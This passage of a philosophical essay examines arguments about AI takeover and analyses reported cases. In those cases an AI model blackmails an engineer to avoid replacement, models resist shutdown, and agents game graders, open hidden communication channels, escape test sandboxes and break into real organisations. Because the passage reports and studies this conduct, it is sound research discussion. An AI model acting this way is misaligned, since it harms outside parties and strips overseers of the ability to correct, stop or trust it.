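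Unlike Searle's argument, this one specifies an ability and what the machine would need it for. But the prediction about conversation now looks wrong, because language models hold long conversations about things that nobody prepared them for. Searle would deny that they understand any of it, but persuasion depends on the effect on the listener. A machine may not need to be very persuasive anyway. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system that still depended on human labour could pay individuals or companies to carry out tasks. The people doing this work wouldn't have to believe in its purpose.

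The philosopher Luciano Floridi makes a more modest claim. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), he says that true AI, by which he means something like HAL or the Terminator, is logically possible but "utterly implausible". He argues that we have no idea how to begin engineering it, partly because we understand so little about how our own brains and intelligence work. But for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, people brewed beer by tasting the result and keeping what worked. Training a neural network is a bit like that, because engineers can measure whether its answers improve without understanding how it produces them.

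Floridi's evidence about the AI of the time was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had to remove from Twitter after 16 hours because it had absorbed the hateful messages users sent it. Tay wasn't ultraintelligent, but the episode ended quickly because Microsoft could take it offline, not because it was stupid. A system no closer to ultraintelligence could do more damage if people had come to rely on it. Floridi might well agree, since his main concern is what people do with the technology. In the title of his 2015 article, *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.*, "H.A.L." stands for "Humanity At Large".

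Calling an outcome implausible is also not enough to support the objection to the success assumption. Most people who insure their houses think they are unlikely to burn down this year, but they still have reason to ask what they would do if it happened.

### Would a machine clever enough to win change its mind?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect. They object to how pessimists combine that claim with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They argue that pessimists mean general intelligence, like a human being's but greater, when they say that a superintelligent machine would be out of human control, but instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal it has been given, when they say that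 it could have any goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two claims, together they don't support the conclusion that AI threatens our existence.

A chess program has no information about the world beyond its 64 squares. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider frame. People do it all the time. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose because an enjoyable afternoon matters more than winning. A foot soldier looks for the best way to carry out an order, but a general may realise that the army should lose this battle to win the war.

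They then imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. Pessimists suppose it could work out that it would win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to say that a machine can think about anything in the world except whether its goal is worth pursuing.

Häggström replies that considering a thought is different from accepting it. A superintelligent machine could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would lead it to reject the idea. A machine that maximises the number of paperclips could likewise consider preserving ecosystems instead. But like the system that divides the water, it would judge a new goal by its current one, so it would almost always refuse. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy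 every paperclip it can find unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip maximiser would then change its goal, because doing so would leave more paperclips in existence.

The reply works for a machine with one fixed final goal. Häggström admits that it is somewhat circular, because he and his opponents disagree about whether an intelligent machine could keep such a goal. People don't seem to have a single goal of this kind. Someone who values both her career and her family can use each to question the other, and may end up changing both. A machine trained on a lot of human writing might be similar. If so, Müller and Cannon would be right that it could revise its goals, but we still wouldn't know which goals it would end up with, since reflection has led some people to oppose slavery and others to join cults.

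Reflection would make a superintelligent machine reliably moral only if an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and discovering it makes the agent follow it. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical about it but thinks it deserves some probability. If *p* is that probability, and *q* is the probability of catastrophe if the Tall Order is false, the overall risk is (1 − *p*) × *q*. Someone who puts *p* at one half and *q* at 10 per cent should put the overall risk at 5 per cent, which is still hardly negligible.

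Even this assumes that the true morality would protect us. Bostrom has considered what would happen if only pleasure mattered. A machine acting on that view would convert as much matter as it could, including us, into whatever form produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggested a compromise in which the machine would use almost all of the accessible universe to produce pleasure and leave the Milky Way to people.

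Pessimists can also infer too much from the orthogonality thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the theoretical possibility of combining intelligence with any goal from a stronger claim about how likely hostile AI is. Bostrom's arguments support the possibility but don't establish which goals engineers are likely to produce.

Müller and Cannon themselves conclude that highly capable instrumental AI could still cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. The system that runs the power stations could be an example. It never had to reason about anything beyond electricity, payments and drones, because officials widened its frame one task at a time.

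### Whose goals are they?

Another reply is that a program can't pursue control because it has no goals. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a 2018 post on the website of the Dutch research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, makes this argument against Omohundro, who had warned that even a chess program might seek more resources. Like Bruiger, the post holds that a chess program's goal of winning belongs to people, who also define the space of possibilities the program searches.

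The post then makes a better argument, which works even if we talk as though programs had goals. A chess program's goal has meaning only within the space it searches, which includes moves such as bringing out a knight but not actions such as buying a faster processor. More computing power will never lead the program to choose an action outside that space. This is correct, and Omohundro's example does need a program with more options than an ordinary chess program has.

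The post considers what would happen if the search space were wider, and dismisses the case as begging the question. It says that if you teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, you shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. But this concedes most of the pessimist's argument, because it accepts that a program with a wide enough range of actions might do the things Omohundro described, whoever the goal belongs to. People are now giving programs a very wide range of actions. A system that can type commands and browse the web has, in principle, the options of anyone with a keyboard. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the leader of an organisation could do the whole job remotely.

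People also don't necessarily know what is in a search space just because they defined it. The researchers who rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes also built its environment, including the bucket. The post therefore makes a good case for keeping a program's options narrow, but it doesn't show that programs with broad options are safe.

### Pseudo-agents

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions the assumption in many arguments for AI risk that a machine would maximise utility, meaning that it would always do whatever produces the best results by one consistent measure. Such a machine would have a reason to control anything that could affect those results. But maximising utility requires calculations far too large for any real machine or person, so every real system that pushes towards a goal is what Grace calls a pseudo-agent. It tends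 to bring the goal about, but it doesn't take every opportunity to do so.

Pseudo-agents range widely, starting with an ordinary thermostat. A better thermostat might also open the windows. At the far extreme, a system might buy research, influence the local culture and build a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Grace thinks many useful machines could stay near the thermostat's end of the range, and she calls these weak pseudo-agents. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". If somebody locked the kitchen, it wouldn't look for the key unless one of its rules required it.

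Pessimists answer that inconsistent systems have a reason to become more consistent. Suppose a system likes apples better than bananas, bananas and oranges equally, oranges better than pears, and pears better than apples. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a penny to swap it for a pear and another penny to swap the pear for an orange. It will swap the orange for a banana for free, then pay a third penny to get its apple back, leaving it where it started but three pennies poorer. A system that noticed this might try to correct its preferences. But Grace points out that it might fail. If it decided to like oranges only as much as pears, for example, its preferences would still be circular. She suspects that mistakes like this are less common than real improvements.

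Firms may not want perfectly consistent machines either. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximisers tend to cause expensive surprises, customers will have a reason to buy tamer machines. She still expects firms to choose machines with more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm will fall on other people.

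This is the most convincing objection to the success assumption so far. Taking control by force or stealth would require a machine to keep pursuing the same end past one obstacle after another, and the objection gives reasons to think that useful machines might not do this. It doesn't depend on consciousness or on any limit to what computers can calculate. But it doesn't show that consistent machines are impossible. Grace presents it as a gap in the pessimist's argument, not a refutation, and notes that humans are alarming enough despite being fairly inconsistent themselves.

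Weak pseudo-agents could also end up with a lot of power if people gave it to them. The system in the power station case might be a collection of reflexes, one of which freezes payments whenever instructions conflict. Each time the ministry tried to return to manual operation, it would set off this reflex and give up, even though the system had no plan to stay in charge.

### The three pillars of agency

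Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three pillars. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome is fully conscious but can't move, so they have none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness is preferring one outcome to another. A program trained only to estimate accurately how likely an X-ray is to show a tumour has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers make one answer count twice as much as the other.

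Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They base this on what agency involves, not on experiments. The sceptics' arguments each concern a different pillar. Landgrebe and Smith deny that machines will have enough intelligence, Grace doubts that they will be sufficiently goal-directed, and the post about chess programs relies on their narrow affordances. If any of them were right about all future machines, a takeover would be unlikely. But Bengio and colleagues think people have to leave a pillar out deliberately, while leading companies are trying to build systems that have all three.

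Scientist AI, a proposed system, would answer questions by estimating probabilities. It would have no goals and very few affordances, or ways to act on the world. The proposal restricts both in case one restriction fails, because each is a matter of degree and a system could acquire goals in ways nobody intended.

People could also restore the missing pillars by repeatedly asking a Scientist AI what an agent would do next to achieve a certain goal, carrying out the answer, and reporting what happened. The program would still have no goals, but together with its user it would form a very capable agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose laws, security measures, and using another copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers. So a difference between humans and machines may protect people only as long as nobody works around it.

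Planning over long periods matters for similar reasons. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system that could plan only a short way ahead would be less able to make complex and dangerous plans. Grace adds that a machine that cared only about winning a timed game of chess would have no reason to spend that time gathering resources. But people could still hand over one task after another to machines with short planning horizons, because the long-term damage would come from the people's own decisions.

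The three pillars don't include consciousness or original intentionality, and a system could have all three without being able to judge whether its goals are good. The features that do affect the chance of success come in degrees, so better engineering could supply them. This weakens the hope that a difference in kind will keep machines from taking control, because no gain in performance is supposed to remove such a difference.

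| Difference | Does it affect the chance of success? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Not as far as anyone has shown | It would matter if some ability that control requires, such as modelling other minds, were impossible without it. |
| Original intentionality | No | The same signals open and close the same circuit breakers, whoever gives them their meaning. |
| Moral autonomy | Possibly, in either direction | A machine that could judge its own goals might give up control, or might find new reasons to keep it. |
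| Coherent goals | Yes | A machine without them is less likely to persist when people resist, but people may still come to depend on it. |
| Long-range planning | Yes | A machine that can't plan far ahead would find it hard to prepare a takeover, but gradual handovers could still happen. |
| Dependence on human labour and infrastructure | Yes | People can withhold what the machine needs, provided they can act together and manage without the machine. |

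A machine could depend on people and still control them. Medieval kings depended on peasants for food but ruled them anyway, because it was hard for the peasants to organise and dangerous for any one of them to refuse. Dependence may still give a machine a reason to keep people alive. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a predator's need to avoid hunting its prey to extinction, and they warn that the protection would disappear if robots could do the work instead.

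People who maintain a machine's power supply would have the same difficulty. They would have a second one if the machine also ran payments and heating, because a strike against it would hurt them first. They would be in a much better position if enough of them still knew how to run the grid by hand. But keeping those people employed and in practice is expensive, and hardest to justify while the machine is working well.

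## What has the behaviour of AI agents shown so far?

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a way to run code. Since 2025 researchers have tested how such agents behave under pressure, and in 2026 some agents broke into the computers of real organisations. We can ask of these cases whether the harm depended on what caused the behaviour, and whether knowing the cause changed the predictions or the remedy.

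### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of an invented company. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's report that the model would often threaten to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic then tested 16 models and found the problem in other companies' models too. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), leading models under enough pressure chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or to stay in operation.

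If the engineer had been real, the threat would have forced him to choose between keeping his secret and doing his job, whether the model dreaded being replaced or felt nothing. So the harm wouldn't have depended on thick agency, the capacity to act on reasons and intentions of one's own.

A forecast, however, depends on why the model wrote the email, and several explanations fit. Training might have left the model with a general tendency to protect itself, in which case we should expect trouble whenever anyone plans to replace it. Or it might have been pursuing its assigned task, and would have accepted a replacement that would continue it. Or it might have continued the story in the most natural way, since a secret affair and a looming deadline resemble the opening of a thriller. These are functional explanations, which describe the conditions that produce the behaviour, and none of them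 settles whether the model is conscious.

Anthropic also had Claude say whether it thought the scenario was real. The model blackmailed the engineer far more often when it said the scenario was real than when it said it was a test. This suggests that a model may look safer than it is if it can tell it is being tested. It doesn't prove that the model's assessment caused the difference, because runs in which a model calls the scenario a test may differ in other ways too.

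### Playing a character

The idea that a model might be continuing a story comes from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). A language model learns to continue text the way human writing usually continues. To turn it into a chatbot, a company adds an opening passage that describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues in that character. But its training text also includes plenty of science fiction in which a machine attacks people to protect itself, so a suitable prompt will lead it to play that machine instead.

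Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to a player in a game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot doesn't settle on one and just gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, the chatbot will name an object, but if it generates that reply again, it may name a different one that fits equally well. They think the same is true of its character. Many characters are compatible with the conversation so far, and each new line narrows them down. So a user who provokes a polite chatbot into making threats hasn't uncovered a character it had all along.

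On this account a chatbot acts, but it doesn't act for itself. Shanahan and colleagues observe, however, that once role-play has real effects, the distinction between playing at acting for oneself and really doing so "starts to look a little moot". For example, a model that plays a blackmailer with a working email account sends a real blackmail email, whereas an actor playing the same role harms nobody.

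The account still helps to predict and correct a model's behaviour. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and it tells you that France are the champions. A person who said this might be lying or sincerely mistaken. Shanahan and colleagues think neither description literally applies to the model, which is playing a knowledgeable assistant from the standpoint of 2018. Giving it newer information corrects the error. Similarly, if a model makes threats because the conversation has come to resemble a story about a threatened machine, changing the conversation may work better than reassuring it.

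But the paper concentrates on models before companies train them further with rewards. An agent trained for months with rewards for finishing difficult tasks may bring the same habits to every role it plays. The role-play account doesn't rule this out, but we can't use it to predict much about what those habits would be.

### What the apes didn't say

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that experiments like the one about blackmail reveal motives. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares these experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird", which caused widespread excitement. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was a sixteen-sign demand for an orange. He found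 that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues think research on AI "scheming", meaning covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want, has similar faults. Some of the evidence is anecdotal. Writers often repeat that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test for bots, but a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing. Some studies lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, which may show only that models follow instructions. In a study of chess, the model o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74 per cent of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating but object that the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, when the model might have played badly.

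They make two criticisms of the blackmail experiment. The first is that the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model, as the experimenters admit. The second is that a sinister story can make an ordinary result look alarming. A model instructed to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better may waver between them. It may waver in the same way if instructed to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down, but people will cite that result as evidence of a threat to humanity.

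These are good reasons not to use a rate from a contrived test as a forecast. An agent that blackmails someone in half of runs when blackmail is the only way to succeed might almost never do so in an office where it could ask a manager. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. We can learn very little from the performance about what the actor wants or how he will behave offstage.

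The comparison with acting is less helpful for judging the danger, because an agent that treats a customer's mailbox as one more scene can still cause real consequences. It is also only partly reassuring that a model did something harmful because its instructions pointed that way, since people also write careless instructions outside experiments. Summerfield and colleagues wouldn't disagree. They say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously, and they distinguish the capability to do something from the propensity to do it. The contrived tests provide some evidence about capability, but measuring propensity requires a wider range of situations and a record of how often the model did nothing harmful.

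### Why did some models resist shutdown?

A 2025 dispute over why some AI models resisted shutdown showed how much the explanation can matter. The research group Palisade gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism and went on to the next problem. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the mechanism, though the models differed greatly in how often.

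Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's test. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* explains that the model resisted shutdown because it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal, the maths, and not because it wanted to survive. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

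Like the system repairing the grid, the model had a local reason to stay on, because being shut down would have spoiled the job it was doing. This and a general tendency to stay on, whatever the job, are both forms of instrumental convergence, but only the local kind should disappear when somebody clearly ranks the instructions. In this test, a sentence in the prompt was enough to remove it in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

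According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter wording mostly reduced resistance to shutdown, but Grok 4's rate rose from 93 to 97 per cent. Palisade's researchers thought that neither ambiguity nor survival behaviour could fully explain the resistance. Their paper also reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow a shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where a developer sets out standing instructions, than when it appeared in the user's message. It is hard to see why the instruction's position would matter if the models were resisting out of a desire to survive.

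*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will do so unless people intervene substantially, and that they will do so when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's experiments support the first claim. However, the paper argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could equally count as evidence against widespread resistance, and that we can probably learn little from the findings about cases where both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

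None of this would help someone who needed the machine to stop at once. If your sleeve is caught in a lathe and the controller keeps the lathe turning to finish the part, you will be hurt just as badly even if the controller only misunderstood its priorities. The cause still matters a great deal to the engineer who has to prevent the next accident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The first real evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of hidden text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards, and meant them to work separately and without the internet. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible.

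Agents that were stuck on these tasks discovered how to leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. They found ways onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the unauthorised message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

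METR concluded that many of the agents already had the right flag when they attacked Hugging Face, because they had worked out how the test generated it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports, such as Fortune (2026) in July, said the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets so that they could pass the test.

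OpenAI wasn't using such a check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

METR tried to identify the agents' motives by using AI systems to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in other agents' attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and finding solutions or attempts for about 30 per cent. METR warns that the two were often hard to separate and that its staff didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. Even so, OpenAI's summary describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident.

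The evidence also comes mostly from chains of thought, the working that these models write out before they act, and Summerfield and colleagues caution against treating this text as an accurate record of the real process. They describe a study in which researchers gave models a hint that often changed their answers, but the models mentioned the hint in their working in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. In the July attack, however, the agents' conduct fits what they wrote. They went on for days after finding a flag, which they would have had no reason to do if they had only wanted a flag.

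The motive made no difference to Hugging Face, which had to replace the same stolen credentials either way. It mattered a lot to OpenAI, because an earlier repair had fixed the software but left in place whatever led the agents to look for weaknesses in it. After heavy activity by agents knocked out the shared software store on 4 July, the security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase an earlier message board. The people in charge of the response didn't know that the agents had been using the store to communicate, and they restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

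OpenAI later identified four patterns behind the behaviour and set out new training to address them. The agents cheated to earn rewards, so OpenAI plans to grade how a model completes a task as well as whether it does. They persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, so OpenAI will reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. They also communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals, so OpenAI is training models to distrust unauthorised instructions. It found that cheating for rewards and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. This suggests that training had strengthened particular habits, which is hard to explain by role-play alone.

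The models' propensity to compromise infrastructure also fell, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, when OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT for ordinary customers. These are the company's own figures, and nobody outside it has shown that the new training works. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigators to check whether a developer's remedies address the root causes of such incidents. METR's own inquiry did not cover that question.

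### Agents that gave up their own chances

The agents' behaviour suggests that survival was not their main goal. Learning about the scorer sometimes required an agent to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own attempt or crash its computer. Other agents asked for volunteers, often among those with little time left, and some agreed. One agent with a lot of time left worried about throwing it away, then concluded "Sacrifice rational." Agents whose runs were about to end also wrote up their discoveries for others, which did not help with their own tasks.

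This doesn't refute Omohundro or Bostrom, who argued that a system will protect itself when doing so serves its goal. Some of these agents had taken on the group's goals, and the group could manage without them. But it counts against seeing the attack as a fight for survival. Monitoring only for self-protection would have missed the agents that sacrificed themselves for the project.

Many agents also noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical. A few refused to take part. One agent asked the others whether it could email a real researcher to request access to a dataset, and another vetoed this as social engineering, although both were working from a computer that agents had broken into. METR found that these doubts rarely limited what the agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack went beyond its instructions but carried on because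 "task impossible, peers doing it". Another hesitated, then continued when a fellow agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. In its search, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but it found no agent that alerted one.

Whether any of this was moral reasoning is debatable. On Taylor's view it probably wasn't, because nothing suggests the agents cared what they were becoming. Either way, a machine's ability to write down the objection to what it is doing turned out to be a weak safeguard.

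### Real computers that looked like props

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in incidents involving six runs. In each run, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with the firm that provided the tests.

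The three models responded differently as signs appeared that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop in any of them. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real computers in the hour or so it was available. The model had noted beforehand that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but later concluded that the company was real and stopped.

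Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company has an obvious interest in that reading, and it fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well than the others, because in those the model identified the system it had reached as real and continued. Anthropic also says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed, and that it will train models to do better. But the general account is plausible, because a mistaken belief can lead to harm that nobody intended, as when an actor kills somebody with a loaded pistol he thinks is a prop.

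The explanation again points to specific fixes. If the models mostly attacked real companies because they mistook them for part of the test, then checking the internet connection, stating which systems are in scope and monitoring the tests as they run should help. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models from going onto the internet. Such a statement would be useless against a model that was determined to do damage. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records that Anthropic also temporarily halted some training and reorganised its safety work.

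In the blackmail experiment, Claude behaved worse when it said the situation was real. In the three uncontrolled incidents, however, mistaking real things for fakes helped cause the harm, and one model stopped when it realised its mistake. So believing that it is in a test doesn't consistently make a model safer or more dangerous. Forecasters need to know how that belief will affect the model's behaviour in the specific task. Anthropic also warns against concluding from these three incidents that newer models behave better.

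If the agents lacked thick agency, as Searle and Nida-Rümelin would say, then they broke into four organisations without it. If they had it, then machines can have what was supposed to set people apart. People can't take comfort from the difference in kind in either case.

### How close did the agents come to control?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained access to its systems but couldn't keep it once people resisted. Most of the important coordinators stopped running simultaneously early on 12 July, and METR thinks an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Some of the remaining agents took this for a technical fault and decided to wait for the service to recover. One posted a note telling the others that a stolen credential no longer worked.

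The agents got further inside OpenAI, where they moved through internal networks between 13 and 19 July and gained administrator access to a research cluster. This gave them real power over some computers, and for several days nobody knew they were acquiring it. An alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and OpenAI began stopping the tests. It later quarantined the model that had driven the attack. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents were trying to keep the cluster permanently, but outsiders know least about this part of the story. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at the period ending on 13 July. Within that period, METR found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but only rarely about hiding from people.

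None of the systems in these cases sought lasting control and obtained it. The cases support the claim that agents without any evident wish to rule can defeat safeguards while pursuing another goal, which is a large part of what pessimists have argued. But they don't support the success assumption, because people stopped the agents after discovering what they were doing. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and feared it might be the last. Pinker could reply that technology becomes safer in this way, since an accident did limited damage and engineers are correcting its causes.

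His reply depends on people noticing accidents in time. Wiener warned in 1960 that people who could stop a machine might learn too late that they ought to, and the record so far is poor. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before OpenAI understood it. One of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but hadn't connected it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

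## Can a machine without a will dominate people, and who would answer for it?

People eventually stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Suppose they fail to stop a more capable system, which then runs a country's power stations and payments and treats everyone rather well. Many people would still object to living under it. Republican philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic, explain well what is wrong with living under a kind ruler, but they developed this explanation for rulers who have a will.

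### Masters and floods

A Roman slave with an easygoing master might go months without an order. He still wasn't free, because he could do as he liked only as long as his master let him. The philosopher Philip Pettit builds an account of freedom on this idea in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). One agent dominates another if it has the power to interfere at will in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for instance by attaching a penalty) or misrepresenting it. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government. Even if the employer lets her speak at election time, she isn't free, because she speaks only with his permission.

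Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as choosing where to live, whom to associate with and how to manage one's own affairs. People need only enough protection from one another to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, a standard he calls the eyeball test.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that a claim of domination is always a complaint against other people, whereas bad weather and disease are misfortunes. A flood doesn't dominate people, even though it can remove more of their options than any employer can. Republican philosophers such as Pettit therefore hold that only agents can dominate, and an agent must be able to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. If a machine without thick agency can't do that, it doesn't dominate the people it rules, and their position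 is more like that of flood victims.

This conclusion comes too quickly. Pettit allows that companies and states can dominate people, though a company presumably feels nothing. The definition of agency he gave with Christian List fits even a simple robot. So Pettit can't exclude the machine just because it feels nothing.

Pettit also says that dominators must be aware of their power, because someone who doesn't know about a power can't use it. This reason doesn't require consciousness, since a machine that keeps a record of what it can switch off, and consults the record when it compares plans, can use its power whether or not it experiences anything. The system in the power station case might work this way and freeze payments because that makes the ministry give up. Or the freeze might be only a reflex, in which case the system has the means to interfere but nothing that could decide to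 use them. On Pettit's account, only the first system dominates the ministry, though officials might find it very hard to tell which one they had.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the more serious wrong is subordination, or standing below someone else in a social hierarchy. Pettit reports that Kolodny thinks only individual human beings can stand in this relation, and that ranking a person below a collective body is a kind of category mistake. Ranking a person below an unconscious machine would presumably be a similar mistake. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable, but on his view people ruled by a machine would at least not be its inferiors. A prisoner might likewise feel some relief when an automatic door replaces a guard who used to sneer at him, even though he is still confined.

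Something like rule by algorithm already exists in some warehouses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the economist Yanis Varoufakis on algorithms that assign work and cut the hours of people who fall short, or even dismiss them. Workers typically have no way to contest these decisions. *Digital Domination (2025)* makes a related complaint that advertising and social media algorithms can influence people without their noticing, and that people have little power over these algorithms. Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that some seemingly more innocent AI systems also dominate citizens, because basic liberties increasingly depend on these systems.

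Republicans usually reply that people dominate other people through systems like these. The warehouse's managers could change the algorithm, so they are the masters. But in the power station case nobody can change the system, so republicans must say either that the system itself dominates people or that nothing does.

Even if nothing does, the comparison with flood victims isn't quite right. Officials chose to hand over the grid, so people have a complaint against them. The system also freezes payments whenever the ministry tries to take back control, whereas a river doesn't rise higher because someone is building a wall. People living under the system therefore have reason to learn what triggers a freeze and avoid doing it, much as they would learn not to provoke a bad-tempered master.

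### A kind master

In 1970 Minsky imagined computers taking control and said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's account to explain why this would be bad even if the computers were fond of us. Many researchers hope to build "friendly AI", a superintelligence that cares about human interests. Sparrow thinks we would still be unfree if they succeeded, because we would be like a pet that has the run of the house only as long as its owner allows it.

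Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered with people only for their own good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one, because power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they can contest how it is used. Having the machine ask people what they want and carry it out, as a civil servant would, doesn't solve this problem. Citizens can overthrow a government that stops listening to them, but writers on superintelligence mostly assume that nobody could overthrow a superintelligent machine. Sparrow also argues that it wouldn't be enough for engineers to guarantee that the machine would never want to harm us, since it still could if it wanted to. People would be free only if it couldn't act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence.

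The philosopher Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, uses an analogy to show why the best case matters. Most of us board planes despite the small risk of a crash because we expect to arrive safely. If the best we could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, we would stay at home whatever the odds. Sparrow similarly thinks that if AI research might really produce a superintelligence, we should reconsider doing it at all.

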